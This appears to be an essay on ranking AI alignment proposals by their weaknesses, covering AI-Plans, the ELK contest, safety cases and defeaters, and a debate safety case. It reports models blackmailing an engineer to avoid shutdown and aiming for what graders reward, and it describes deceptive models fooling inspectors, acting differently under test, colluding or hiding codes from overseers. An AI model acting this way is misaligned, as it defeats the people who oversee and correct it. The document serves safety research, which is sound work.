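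| 60 percent for every plan | .24 |
| 40 percent for every plan | .28 |
| 70 percent for the six that succeed, 50 percent for the four that fail | .15 |

Someone who starts at 80 percent benefits from becoming less confident, but at 40 percent they are as far from the truth as when they began. The reviewer in the last row does much better than any of the others because they know which plans are weaker, even though they are slightly more confident on average than someone who says 60 percent for everything.

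A premortem that lowers confidence in every alignment proposal by the same amount doesn't help a funder rank them. It could still be useful if it uncovers weaknesses that ordinary reviewers miss, such as those that reviewers in the study by Si and colleagues noticed only after the work was done. Researchers could test this by running premortems on a set of ideas, having other people carry out every idea, and checking how often the imagined failures occurred.

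## Alignment proposals that have been judged by their weaknesses

No published study appears to have applied all eight steps of ACH to alignment proposals. But three kinds of work have each used part of the method and judged proposals mainly by their weaknesses: a public website that ranked plans, a contest in which one counterexample could rule out an entry, and papers that compare many proposals at once.

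### A public ranking of plans by their criticisms

The closest case is AI-Plans, a website that Kabir Kumar and others started in 2023. In their original design, anyone could post an alignment plan or a criticism of one, and users would vote on the criticisms but not on the plans. The site would rank plans by the sum of their criticisms' scores, lowest first. The founders reasoned that a whole plan is hard to judge but a single criticism may be easier.

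This total is close to an inconsistency score, but the site had no matrix. Each plan had its own list of criticisms, and nobody had to check whether a criticism of one plan applied equally to the others. A weakness that all plans share should not affect their ranking, but on AI-Plans it would count only against the plans where someone had posted it.

*Even briefer summary of ai-plans.com* describes a scheme to give more weight to the votes of users whose own criticisms had scored well. Alignment researchers could also start with a slightly heavier vote if they linked an account from a research site and a moderator approved. This should help if good critics are also good judges of criticism, but it gives the first successful critics more say in who succeeds next. If most early users happened to distrust interpretability, criticisms of it would score well, their writers would gain heavier votes,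 and those votes would raise the next criticism of it. The founders worried about friends voting for one another and considered reducing the weight of votes between users who nearly always agreed, but this would probably also penalize competent judges who reached the same conclusions independently.

The founders also tried to prevent plans from ranking well merely because nobody had examined them. Critics would earn the most points for criticising plans that had attracted little criticism. An author could respond by posting a new version of the plan and marking the criticisms it answered, and the site would carry over the rest. Safety engineers similarly track defeaters, which are stated reasons to doubt a claim. However, the author alone decided what counted as an answer, at least until someone reposted the criticism.

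One commenter in the launch discussion pointed out that the site needed voters with good judgment before its votes could identify anyone with good judgment. They also thought that many plans take more background to understand than they seem to, sometimes hours of conversation with the person who proposed them. Kumar's team replied that poor communication is a weakness that critics can point out and the author can fix. That is reasonable if other people have to carry out the plan, but it means that a plan that would work could lose points for being hard to explain.

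The same commenter doubted whether "plan" and "criticism" were the right categories. Many researchers explore one concept or technique that might become part of a larger plan. When a critic objects that a plan assumes something nobody has established, the best response may be to investigate the assumption rather than rewrite the plan. In Heuer's terms, such a plan is unproven rather than disproved, but the criticism would still add to the total against it.

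AI-Plans, which had counted only criticisms, later let users post strengths as well as vulnerabilities. A plan's score became the total for its strengths minus the total for its vulnerabilities. This includes support, which the inconsistency score leaves out, but it allows strengths to outweigh a fatal flaw. Suppose a plan has three strengths worth 8 points each and a vulnerability worth 20 points that would certainly make it fail. It scores 4 and ranks above a plan that has no fatal flaw but scores 0 because its one strength and one vulnerability cancel out.

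By January 2024, the site had more than 100 plans and more than 150 critiques, or roughly one or two per plan. With so few critiques, a plan's score depended heavily on who happened to look at it. New plans still started at the top. A visitor later noticed that only one plan had a score above zero, and concluded that the community was good at criticising plans but offered little to replace them. Users may also have found it easier to think of vulnerabilities than strengths. An unexamined plan with a score of zero would have scored at least as high as every plan but one.

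Greg Colbourn, who supported the project on the funding site Manifund, valued it for showing that there were basically no workable plans if powerful AI arrives soon. He may be right about the plans, but a zero on this scale doesn't correspond to any particular chance of success, so low scores can't show that every plan would fail.

AI-Plans has since begun doing research as well as reviewing it. *Directly try solving alignment for 5 weeks* invited people to join small teams in August 2025 and test methods that might work on superintelligent systems. In *Kabir Kumar's Shortform*, Kumar also mentions putting together another research team and organising a fellowship. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the site's ranking with experts' opinions of the plans.

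### How far experts agree about a criticism

AI-Plans held contests for the best criticisms, which provide some evidence on whether experts agree about them. By AI-Plans' count, the first two contests drew more than 110 entries. For the December 2023 contest, the organisers asked contestants to work in pairs. One person argued that a claimed strength or weakness was real, and the other argued that it wasn't. They swapped sides the next day and then wrote up the result.

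*Review of alignment plan critiques* gives the scores from five judges, who didn't know who had written the entries. The table shows accuracy scores out of 10 for four of the criticisms, except that Nate Soares, then president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), usually gave a single overall rating. A dash means the judge gave no score.

| Proposal criticised | Ramana Kumar | Peter Park | Charbel-Raphaël Segerie | Nate Soares | Anonymous judge |
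|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | 9 | – | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Learning directly from people's preferences between pairs of answers | 9 | 8.5 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Goals that give a system no reason to interfere with its off button | 8.5 | 9 | – | 2 | – |
| Relying on mathematical proofs of safety | – | – | 8.5 | 0 | – |

The criticism of mathematical proofs was that a proof describes a simplified model of the world, and a superintelligent system might exploit the differences between the two. Segerie thought this was a good point that could have been more technical. Soares gave it 0 because he thought the right objection was that nothing anyone could prove about a very capable AI program would convince us it was safe. On AI-Plans, the two judges' votes on this criticism would have opposed each other.

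Soares was much harsher than the other judges. His 14 ratings averaged 2.5, while Park's nine scores for accuracy averaged 7.5. No two judges scored the same set of entries, so a harsh judge could distort the ranking. The organisers' averages also gave twice as much weight to a judge who scored accuracy and communication separately as to one who gave a single rating. Counting each judge once would lower the average for the criticism of weak-to-strong generalisation from 6.3 to 5.75. That criticism won third prize, although two others had higher published averages, 6.4 and 6.7.

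The judges agreed more on which criticisms were best than on how good they were. Soares and Segerie scored the same 12 criticisms, and their scores have a correlation of only .25. Without the criticism of mathematical proofs, the correlation rises to .73. Twelve criticisms are too few for firm conclusions, but a site could reasonably use experts' votes to rank the criticisms of a single plan. The totals for different plans may not be comparable, especially if different experts voted on them.

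### Rejecting a proposal with one counterexample

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, a research group that Paul Christiano founded, held a contest whose entrants had to get past every objection on a list. The problem was eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people cannot check. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* explains it with a system that guards a diamond in a vault. A robber might steal the diamond and tamper with the cameras so that it still seems to be there. The system may know about the theft, and its developers want it to say so when they ask.

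Developers can train a "reporter" to answer questions about what the system knows, but they can reward only the answers they can check. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. A direct translator gives the answer that the system's own knowledge supports. A human simulator gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe, so it would confirm that the diamond was safe. The aim was to find a training method that produces the translator.

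Researchers at the Alignment Research Center divide Christiano's search for failure stories between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a possible situation in which it would produce the human simulator. By the time of the contest, the Center could break every method it had thought of. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* condensed these counterexamples into nine features of a difficult case. For instance, translating the system's knowledge into human terms might be far more complicated than simulating a human, and tampering might leave no trace that anyone could find later. An entry won at least $5,000 if it handled all nine, which would force the breaker to find a new counterexample.

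In a typical exchange, the builder might start by proposing to reward reporters whose answers vary more. If the diamond is safe in one case and a fake video hides its theft in another, the human simulator gives the same answer both times, while the translator gives different answers. The breaker replies that a reporter could earn the reward by varying its answers at random. The builder then tries rewarding answers that help a second AI system with some task, since random answers shouldn't help. But the reporter could encode information for the second system in its choice of words.

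The builder can strip out differences in wording and require the answers to agree with one another. The breaker then has to assume that the reporter can hide its code in details that nobody can check, such as events on the far side of the moon. The Center considered this a substantial extra assumption and gave prizes to entries that forced the breaker to make it. Entries that the simpler code could defeat received only honourable mentions.

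One counterexample was enough because the Center wanted a method that would work in every possible case. The claim that a method does so is universal, like "all swans are white", so Popper's logic applies to it much better than to most intelligence hypotheses. But a method that fails in one strange case might still work in nearly all the cases developers will meet, and the Center acknowledged that its difficult situations might never arise in practice. A company therefore can't use the Center's verdicts to decide which of two imperfect methods is safer.

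The contest attracted 197 proposals. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, 32 won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and another 24 received $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. The Center had offered up to $50,000 for a proposal that was new to it and either looked promising enough or could be broken only with a new idea, but no proposal won that much.

The contest avoided most double counting because nobody added up the objections. A proposal's result depended on the easiest counterexample that could defeat it, so describing that counterexample in three different ways wouldn't have made the result any worse. The organisers also grouped about 90 percent of the submissions into families according to the counterexamples that defeated them, which showed how much the proposals overlapped. The results list 29 credits to people or teams under six prize-winning strategies,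 and 16 of those credits are for versions of one idea, which is to make the reporter useful to a second AI system. A funder who supported all 16 would be relying on the same assumption each time.

Strategies that looked different could also share a counterexample. Some contestants wanted to detect a human simulator by checking how easily it could be adapted to predict people's behaviour. Others wanted to penalise reporters that could easily be adapted to work with many different AI systems. A reporter scrambled to make it hard to adapt would defeat both strategies, so it should count as one objection in any tally across the field.

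The grouping still took judgment. Some contestants proposed penalising reporters that consult too many parts of the AI system, hoping that a human simulator would need to consult more of them. The organisers replied with a counterexample that had the same structure as one they had already listed but wasn't technically the same, and they were unsure whether it should disqualify those entries from a prize. They avoided the question because most of the proposals had other features that took a more complex counterexample to defeat. Someone merging objections in a matrix would have to decide whether the two counterexamples count as one.

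The organisers warned that failure to win a prize did not consistently indicate a proposal's value. Their standards had shifted a little between the two halves of the contest, and they expected that they had made mistakes. The rules favoured early entries, because later ones also had to overcome any counterexamples the organisers had posted during the contest.

Researchers evidently didn't abandon ELK, even though every known method failed in the worst case. The Center went on to publish a paper on formalising the presumption of independence, an open problem that had become central to its approach to ELK. Other researchers continued to work on extracting what models know, and Arb Research's 2025 review lists nine outputs on the subject.

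### The same questions for every proposal

Critics on AI-Plans could raise any objection they liked, which makes plans hard to compare. Hubinger (2020) assessed every proposal in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* on the same four questions. Two concern outer alignment (whether the training goal is right) and inner alignment (whether the model pursues it). The other two concern competitiveness. One is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could train a system this way without losing that lead, and the other is whether the finished system could do what people want advanced AI to do.

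Judging every proposal by the same questions prevents any from looking good merely because critics have ignored it. Hubinger also thinks any plan for building safe advanced AI needs good answers to all four questions, so a very safe plan would still fail if it were useless.

Hubinger's assessments are mostly conditional. The first proposal is to train AI agents in a simulated world that rewards honesty and cooperation, then inspect them for deception before using them. He doubts that anyone could predict which behaviour such a complex world would reward in the long run, and agents might learn to cooperate with one another but not with people. Inspection could plausibly catch a model pursuing a crude substitute for the intended goal, but a deceptive model might fool the inspectors, so he would build the checks into training. The training could also cost much more than training on text alone,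 but that wouldn't matter if there were no cheaper way to build powerful AI. An analyst would have to know about the alternatives before deciding whether to score the cost as a minus.

Hubinger gives no scores, and he ordered the proposals only to make them easier to explain. Ranking them would require combining the four answers, and adding them up would be a mistake. Suppose one proposal has a 90 percent chance of passing each of three tests and a 20 percent chance of passing the fourth, while another has a 65 percent chance of passing each of the four. The first has the higher average, 72.5 percent. But if the tests are independent, its chance of passing all four is 14.6 percent, compared with 17.9 percent for the second.

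The 11 proposals also share many parts. Five are versions of amplification, in which a person answers hard questions with the help of an AI model, the model learns to imitate the answers, and the person then uses the improved model to answer harder questions. Four of those five, and one other proposal, use relaxed adversarial training, which penalises the model whenever an overseer thinks it might cause a catastrophe. A sound objection to either technique would therefore weaken nearly half of the proposals.

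In 2020, Hubinger thought that amplification would probably be competitive for tasks that mainly require thinking, such as general decision-making. Five years later, Dung and Mai knew of no leading AI system trained this way. They attributed this to the cost of having a person break every task into smaller ones. If they are right, competitiveness has so far been the most important question about amplification. But developers' lack of interest doesn't show whether a system trained this way would be safe.

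In July 2022, Soares published an essay on how various plans miss the hard parts of alignment. He assessed proposals from across the field against a problem he calls the sharp left turn. He expects an AI system's capabilities to start generalising very widely at some point, while its alignment doesn't generalise as well, which would probably break many of the safeguards that had worked until then. He argued that researchers were neglecting this problem, though he thought some of the proposals had promise.

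This is like an ACH matrix in which one row outweighs all the others. If Soares is right about the sharp left turn, a plan that doesn't address it will probably fail however few other objections it faces, and counting objections would badly mislead a funder. Someone who expects capabilities and alignment to improve together would give the row little weight and might rank the plans differently. Heuer's sixth step, testing how far the conclusion depends on a few critical items, is therefore essential for an argument like this. Soares seems to have applied a similar standard when he judged the contest 17 months later. He complained that most of the criticisms were shallow, and in one case he wanted more discussion of what happens when the system in training becomes qualitatively more capable.

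### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai's 2025 comparison looks most like an ACH matrix. They judged whether each of seven alignment techniques was vulnerable to each of seven general failure modes, to find out whether the techniques would fail together.

In the table, "Yes" means the technique is vulnerable, and a question mark means Dung and Mai were unsure. "Too costly" means developers might refuse to pay for the technique or to accept a less capable system. "Emergent misalignment" is the broad bad behaviour that researchers saw after training models on insecure code. The last column, which Dung and Mai don't include, counts the "Yes" entries.

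| Technique | Too costly | Extreme or sudden gains in capability | Early deception | Collusion between AI systems | Emergent misalignment | Checking work is no easier than doing it | Alignment training generalises badly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 |
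| Debate | ? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Yes | ? | No | ? | No | No | No | 1 |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | 2 |

The three cheap training methods at the top share nearly all their weaknesses. Weak-to-strong generalisation and AI feedback have identical rows, so combining them protects against nothing new. Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on these methods is very risky. They also call for more research on generalisation from alignment training, because every technique except Scientist AI depends on it.

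Debate and representation engineering have almost opposite weaknesses. Debate might expose a deceptive system that could fool representation engineering, and representation engineering doesn't depend on people's ability to judge an argument. The only definite weakness they share is bad generalisation. Dung and Mai therefore recommend finding out whether the two can work together. A funder who ranked techniques by their totals would probably have passed over debate, which has five vulnerabilities, and missed this combination.

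By the same reasoning, Scientist AI and representation engineering look even better together, because for each failure mode, at least one of them avoids it. But cost differs from the other columns, because adding a cheap technique won't persuade developers to pay for Scientist AI. If they refuse, they will be left with representation engineering and its two weaknesses. Dung and Mai therefore suggest that publicly funded projects, which face less commercial pressure, may be better placed to develop Scientist AI.

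The totals are fragile because Dung and Mai's text doesn't always match their table. In the text, they suggest that the systems working on different parts of a task in iterated amplification might deceive people or collude, and they call high capability a failure mode of Scientist AI. Counting these problems would raise iterated amplification's total from two to four and Scientist AI's to two. Scientist AI would then tie for first place with representation engineering, and iterated amplification would fall behind both.

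Some of the columns also overlap. High capability and hard checking both defeat human feedback mostly because people can't judge the work. Bad generalisation and early deception overlap too, since one way to generalise badly is to learn to be honest only during training. Merging each pair into one column would reduce human feedback from five vulnerabilities to three and debate from five to four, so they would no longer tie. Representation engineering would drop to one and tie with Scientist AI.

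A "No" can also mean either that a proposal might prevent a failure or that the failure doesn't apply to it. Representation engineering might prevent emergent misalignment by altering the internal features that cause it. Human feedback avoids collusion only because it doesn't use a second AI system, so adding it to debate wouldn't stop the debaters from colluding. Human feedback would help only if it could keep the system safe after debate had failed.

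Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory and expect to revise it as new evidence appears. Two people made all 49 judgments, mostly based on arguments rather than experiments. The table is more useful for finding techniques with different weaknesses than for choosing the best one.

### Objections in the annual reviews

Arb Research's annual review, whose 2025 edition was the third, covers far more of the field. Its lists of critiques are useful for building a matrix, but the number of critiques is a poor measure of an agenda's weaknesses, partly because critics have examined some agendas more than others.

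Another reason is that some entries are wrong. A reader from AE Studio, a company whose work the review covers, reported that the critique listed against the company's agenda didn't exist. The link led to a placeholder address, and the titles of three papers in the same entry also seemed invented. The reader suspected that a language model was responsible. Arb Research states that people wrote the whole review, and it has published an account of how they used language models. Anyone who counted that critique would have marked the agenda down for an objection nobody had made.

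Some entries state an agenda's assumptions more openly than others. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inference-time* (2025) page, on steering a model by altering its internal activity while it runs, lists about a dozen assumptions, including that deception is hard for a model without practice, that models learn roughly human concepts, and that training a model towards what people want also steers it away from what they don't. The review's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) page describes the steps by which the research might succeed but has no similar list. A critic could quickly turn the first page into a dozen objections. Dung and Mai's six vulnerabilities suggest that weak-to-strong generalisation needs assumptions too, but the critic would have to work them out.

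The totals also depend on where the reviewers draw the line between agendas. Splitting a large agenda in two could halve the number of critiques against each part, even if none of them had been answered. For 2025, the reviewers reorganised the review and defined agendas more by type of solution. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety notes that they also tried sorting the work automatically, but the result wasn't very good.

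A reader of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) asked for a table that would fit on one screen, perhaps with the main problems of alignment along one side. The review's 2025 website comes close by linking agendas to a list of core problems taken from one particular view of the field. Its *Orthodox Problems* (2025) page shows which agendas could address each problem, but not how likely any of them is to solve it. To turn the page into something like an ACH matrix, reviewers would have to judge every agenda against every problem, including problems an agenda was never meant to solve.

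## Counting answered objections in safety cases

Authors on AI-Plans could reply to criticisms by posting a new version of their plan. Safety engineers keep objections and replies together more thoroughly when they write safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Graydon (2016) writes in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* that some industries have used safety cases for many years, partly to show an outside assessor that the developer has dealt with the hazards.

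A safety case is an argument that a single system is safe, so it doesn't rank anything. But a funder could request one for each alignment proposal and compare the objections left unanswered.

### Gaining confidence by removing doubts

In 2013, *Eliminative Induction*, by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, proposed judging a safety case by the doubts about it that have been removed. The approach became known as eliminative argumentation. Its users look for reasons to doubt each part of the case, called defeaters, and try to show that each one is false. A successful test adds confidence only if it removes a particular doubt.

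Goodenough and colleagues illustrate the three kinds of defeater with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. Tweety might be a penguin.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. Tweety might really be a bat.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason why the claim may not follow even if the evidence is sound. Tweety might belong to a species that flies but be too young to do so.

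In a more practical example, the claim is that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous, and the evidence is an expert review and a log that shows no user errors. Goodenough and colleagues list six doubts, including that the experts may have reviewed an old design and that the people who tested the keypad may not have been typical users. They treat four of the six as eliminated and write their confidence as 4|6, which they read as "four out of six".

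### Seven answers out of ten

Suppose a developer claims that a model doesn't deliberately mislead the programmers who use it. The developer's evidence is that a detector reading the model's internal activity found no sign of deception in 10,000 responses. Critics raise ten objections, and the developer answers seven.

| Doubt about | Defeater | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | Programmers have caught the model misleading them | Yes |
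| The claim | Testers have found prompts that make it mislead them | Yes |
| The claim | It misleads people who write in other languages | Yes |
| The evidence | The developer tested an older version | Yes |
| The evidence | The detector was off for part of the test | Yes |
| The evidence | The log is missing some results | Yes |
| The evidence | Somebody deleted awkward results | Yes |
| The inference | The detector misses unfamiliar kinds of deception | No |
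| The inference | The model behaves differently when it recognises a test | No |
| The inference | Further training could change the model | No |

The developer's confidence of 7|10 means that seven of the ten doubts have been answered, not that the claim has a 70 percent chance of being true. Suppose the seven answers are conclusive and the three open doubts are independent. If each open doubt has a 5 percent chance of being correct, the argument has an 86 percent chance of surviving all three. If each has a 40 percent chance, the argument's chance falls to 22 percent. Even if the argument fails, the model might still be honest. Similarly, 0|10 would mean that nobody had answered any of the doubts, but the claim could still be true.

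A score of 7|10 is also not necessarily better than 3|4, although it includes more answers. The developer could combine the three doubts about the claim into one, the last three doubts about the evidence into another, and the three about the inference into a third, and the same case would then score 3|4. Splitting and merging rows causes the same problem in an ACH matrix. Graydon cites an example from an earlier report by Goodenough and colleagues in which the same claim and evidence give either 1|2 or 3|4.

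Comparing scores between different systems is no more reliable. Suppose another developer has a score of 3|4. If the one open doubt has a 5 percent chance of being correct, the argument has a 95 percent chance of surviving, which is better than 86 percent. If the doubt has a 40 percent chance of being correct, the argument has only a 60 percent chance. Goodenough and colleagues advise readers to look mainly at the residual doubt, meaning the defeaters that remain, because these show where more work might help.

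### A rank that became a count

The notation comes from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who developed an idea that Francis Bacon published in 1620. Graydon explains that Cohen meant it as a rank. Scientists in a field would agree on a list of tests. The first would vary the factor most likely to expose a false hypothesis, and each later test would include all the earlier ones. Cohen's example was Karl von Frisch's work on whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch trained bees to find food on blue card, then varied things like shape and smell in case the bees were relying on those instead.

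A hypothesis that passes the first three of five such tests has better support than one that passes only the first two. But the ranks don't show how much better, and ranks from different lists aren't comparable. Goodenough and colleagues kept Cohen's notation but dropped the ordering, so a developer with one serious doubt and one minor doubt scores 1|2 after removing either. They reply that developers wouldn't list minor doubts. Even so, serious doubts can differ greatly in importance.

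Cohen's original version would suit a funder better, because it ranks hypotheses that have faced the same tests. Alignment researchers would first have to agree on a list of tests and their order, which would be difficult when they disagree about which problems matter most.

### A place for replies

An analyst using ACH who learns of a good reply to an objection can change the rating or delete the row. The total then looks as if nobody had raised the objection, and the matrix has no place for the reply. Eliminative argumentation keeps both the objection and the reply on record, so a critic can challenge the reply. This is useful for alignment proposals, whose supporters often have an answer to a well-known objection. An advantage of ACH is that it makes the analyst consider the same evidence under every hypothesis.

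Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, give an example of a reply that only partly answers an objection. An electrician argues that a new light is in working order because the bulb, the switch and the wiring all work. A critic objects that any of them might soon fail. The electrician replies that the bulb is a long-life LED, but this doesn't address the switch or the wiring. The objection therefore remains open, and the claim about the light is "unsupported", which is different from false. An inconsistency score can count an uninvestigated objection as much as a confirmed one.

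### Objections that nobody lists

The developer in the example could raise the score from 7|10 to 7|7 by leaving out the three open doubts, or to 17|20 by adding ten that are easy to answer. Counting only the residual doubts would remove the benefit of adding easy doubts, but not of leaving out open ones. Goodenough and colleagues accept that people can always think of more doubts, and they stop when no further doubt seems credible. They also list the possibility of a missing doubt as a defeater in its own right, which reminds reviewers to look for gaps, but the reviewers still have to find them.

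Scoring a safety case by probability can also reward omission. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a calculation that multiplies together the confidence in each part of an argument. If three parts have probabilities of 95, 95 and 80 percent, the result is 72 percent, and deleting the weakest part raises it to 90 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the conclusion no longer follows without the missing part, so reviewers should reject the argument before anyone calculates a probability, but this works only if the reviewers notice what is missing.

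Other formulas have similar problems. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study in which Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence and found that all of them could give implausible results. The summary of *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* adds that supporters of these methods usually defend them with an example that gives a plausible answer, rather than with a controlled experiment or a historical study.

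Language models can quickly lengthen a list of objections, but people may not agree on which objections are good. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) studied 172 objections, or defeaters, that GPT-4, now an old model, wrote for two safety cases, one for a car's cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Two reviewers scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on how well it described what was wrong, where, and why. Their agreement ranged from −.02 to .44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When scoring the reasons given, they agreed on 42 of 75 cruise-control defeaters, about as many as chance would predict.

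Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to do the scoring. It averaged .84 out of 1 on a measure that seems to credit a match with either reviewer, but only .43 to .69 when compared with one reviewer at a time. The higher figure is less impressive than it looks because whenever the reviewers disagreed about what was wrong or why, one had given a 1 and the other a 2, so a program that always answered 2 would match one of them. The trained program gave a 2 to 86 of the 92 reasons in the test.

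Better records might at least make these disagreements easier to examine. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and concluded that poor documentation lets developers manipulate an audit and create false confidence. They propose a card for each defeater that records who raised it, how severe it is, how people have replied and what risk remains. They applied the cards to two systems but have not yet tested them with users. Neither of these 2026 studies checked whether the listed defeaters predicted real failures.

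### Judging the doubts that remain

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 deals with the unequal weight of doubts by requiring developers to judge each one. They must refute the doubt, called a defeater, change the argument or the system to remove it, or record it as a residual doubt and explain why it is acceptable. The explanation must cover how likely they are to be wrong about the doubt and the worst that could happen if they are.

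Developers can't accept a "significant" doubt, which is one whose risk is above an agreed threshold. They can accept minor doubts if the combined risk also stays below the threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby say of minor doubts that "10 might be OK, but not 100". Some doubts, such as warnings about coding style, are negligible even in large numbers.

In the example with ten defeaters, the score of 7|10 gives equal weight to the possibility that the model recognises tests and the doubt about further training. The first would probably be significant, because it could make all 10,000 results uninformative. The second might be acceptable if the developer repeated the test after every change.

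This is a better way to treat objections, but it only tests whether a case is acceptable and doesn't rank unfinished ones. Most alignment proposals would fail. Bloomfield and Rushby also had in mind conventional systems such as aircraft controls, which their developers understand almost completely, but nobody understands advanced AI models that well.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to advanced AI and proposes a way to decide which defeaters developers should investigate first. An order of investigation may be more useful to a research funder than a ranking of plans, since the funder has to choose what to investigate next.

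### A safety case for debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, sets out how a developer might one day argue that a system trained by debate is safe. In its scenario, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman agent for AI research. Developers send a question to an offline data centre, where the agent works for perhaps 12 hours and produces something like a research paper, and then they reset the data centre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

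The argument depends on four claims:

1. Training has made the agent good at debate, so that neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. An agent that debates this well gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. The error rate stays low during use, because the developers continue the training.
4. An agent that makes so few errors can't cause unacceptable harm.

The second claim relies on a new form of debate in which one AI system breaks its answer into smaller claims and another estimates the probability of each. The table lists the sketch's main open assumptions.

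| Assumption | How it could fail | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The debaters try the strategies that training would reward | A model avoids a good counterargument so that training won't reinforce it | No reliable guarantee exists |
| False arguments lose | An argument contains a flaw that neither debater has enough computing power to find | The new form of debate may solve this, but the case needs a proof |
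| The result is stable | Small changes in the estimated probabilities change the final answer | None yet |
| Human judges make few systematic errors | Debaters exploit a bias that the judges share | Trial debates could provide some |

Buhl and colleagues describe some of these doubts as more important than others, though they don't score or formally rank them. They call the lack of a guarantee in the first row a major gap, and they expect good human judgment to be one of the hardest parts to secure. Instability matters less for safety, because the system would give no answer to an unstable question. They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

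Counting the defeaters would give a misleading picture of the sketch. The text has twelve numbered defeaters, including the worry that good research judgment may be hard to defend in a debate and the possibility that copies of the agent coordinate despite the resets. Only one, the objection that the agent might manipulate its own training, has a reply that would eliminate it. That reply assumes the agent won't be capable enough. A strict reader could score the sketch 1|12. A more generous reader might also accept the resets as an answer to slow sabotage, and outside inspections as an answer to developers who ignore the rules, and score it 3|12.

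Neither score includes the major gap, because the first three assumptions in the table appear in the text as claims that need evidence, without defeater numbers. A matrix that lists only the numbered defeaters would therefore omit one of the sketch's most serious problems.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for justifying a system after its developers have built it, whereas established industries use them to manage hazards throughout a system's life. The debate sketch is less open to this criticism than most, because it describes a system that doesn't exist yet and includes training and checks during use. It was also the first detailed sketch of its kind for alignment, so a funder in 2025 could have read a dozen numbered objections to debate and found no comparable list for any rival proposal.

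## A worked comparison of three alignment proposals

This small matrix rates three alignment proposals against six reasons for doubt. It can show how stable a ranking of the proposals would be. The ratings are illustrative, and a specialist could reasonably change many of them.

The same test applies to all three proposals. Suppose a developer wants to give long, unsupervised tasks to a model somewhat more capable than today's best. A proposal passes if it would, on its own, keep the developer from relying on a model that deliberately works against them. A rating of −2 means the weakness gives a strong reason to expect the proposal to fail this test, −1 means a moderate reason, and 0 means little or no reason.

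### The three proposals

Developers who train a model on written principles start with a document, often called a constitution, that explains how the model should behave and why. They then train the model on texts about the constitution, stories about AI systems that follow it, and examples of good answers. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They measured how often a model in a fictional scenario blackmailed an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. Training on the constitution and the stories cut the rate from 65 to 19 percent.

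In debate, two AI systems would argue before a human judge, and developers would use the judge's verdicts to train them, in the hope that honest arguments usually win. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments before and after they read a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41 to 58 percent, but it did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. The results were mixed when weaker AI models acted as judges.

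Auditors who read a model's internal workings look for signs of goals or knowledge that the model doesn't reveal in its answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training. In about 5 percent of the sampled episodes, the monitor found signs that the model was aware of being graded, although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned it. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader in another model, Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed, so these representations seem to affect what models do.

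### Six reasons for doubt

**Training can teach models to aim for what the grader rewards**, where the grader is the automated process that scores their work during training. Højmark and colleagues took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, then trained copies of each on invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and others learned the reverse. The researchers then gave the copies coding tasks that required choosing between keeping a promise and finishing the task.

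| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

This is an observation, although the models lacked the safety training that written principles would provide. Written principles get −2 because the late version mostly ignored what it had learned about its developers' wishes, and a constitution is a statement of those wishes. Debate gets only −1 because debaters are supposed to please the judge, so the habit does harm mainly when the judge is wrong or absent. Auditing gets 0 because it doesn't reward the model for anything, and monitors have already detected unspoken awareness of graders.

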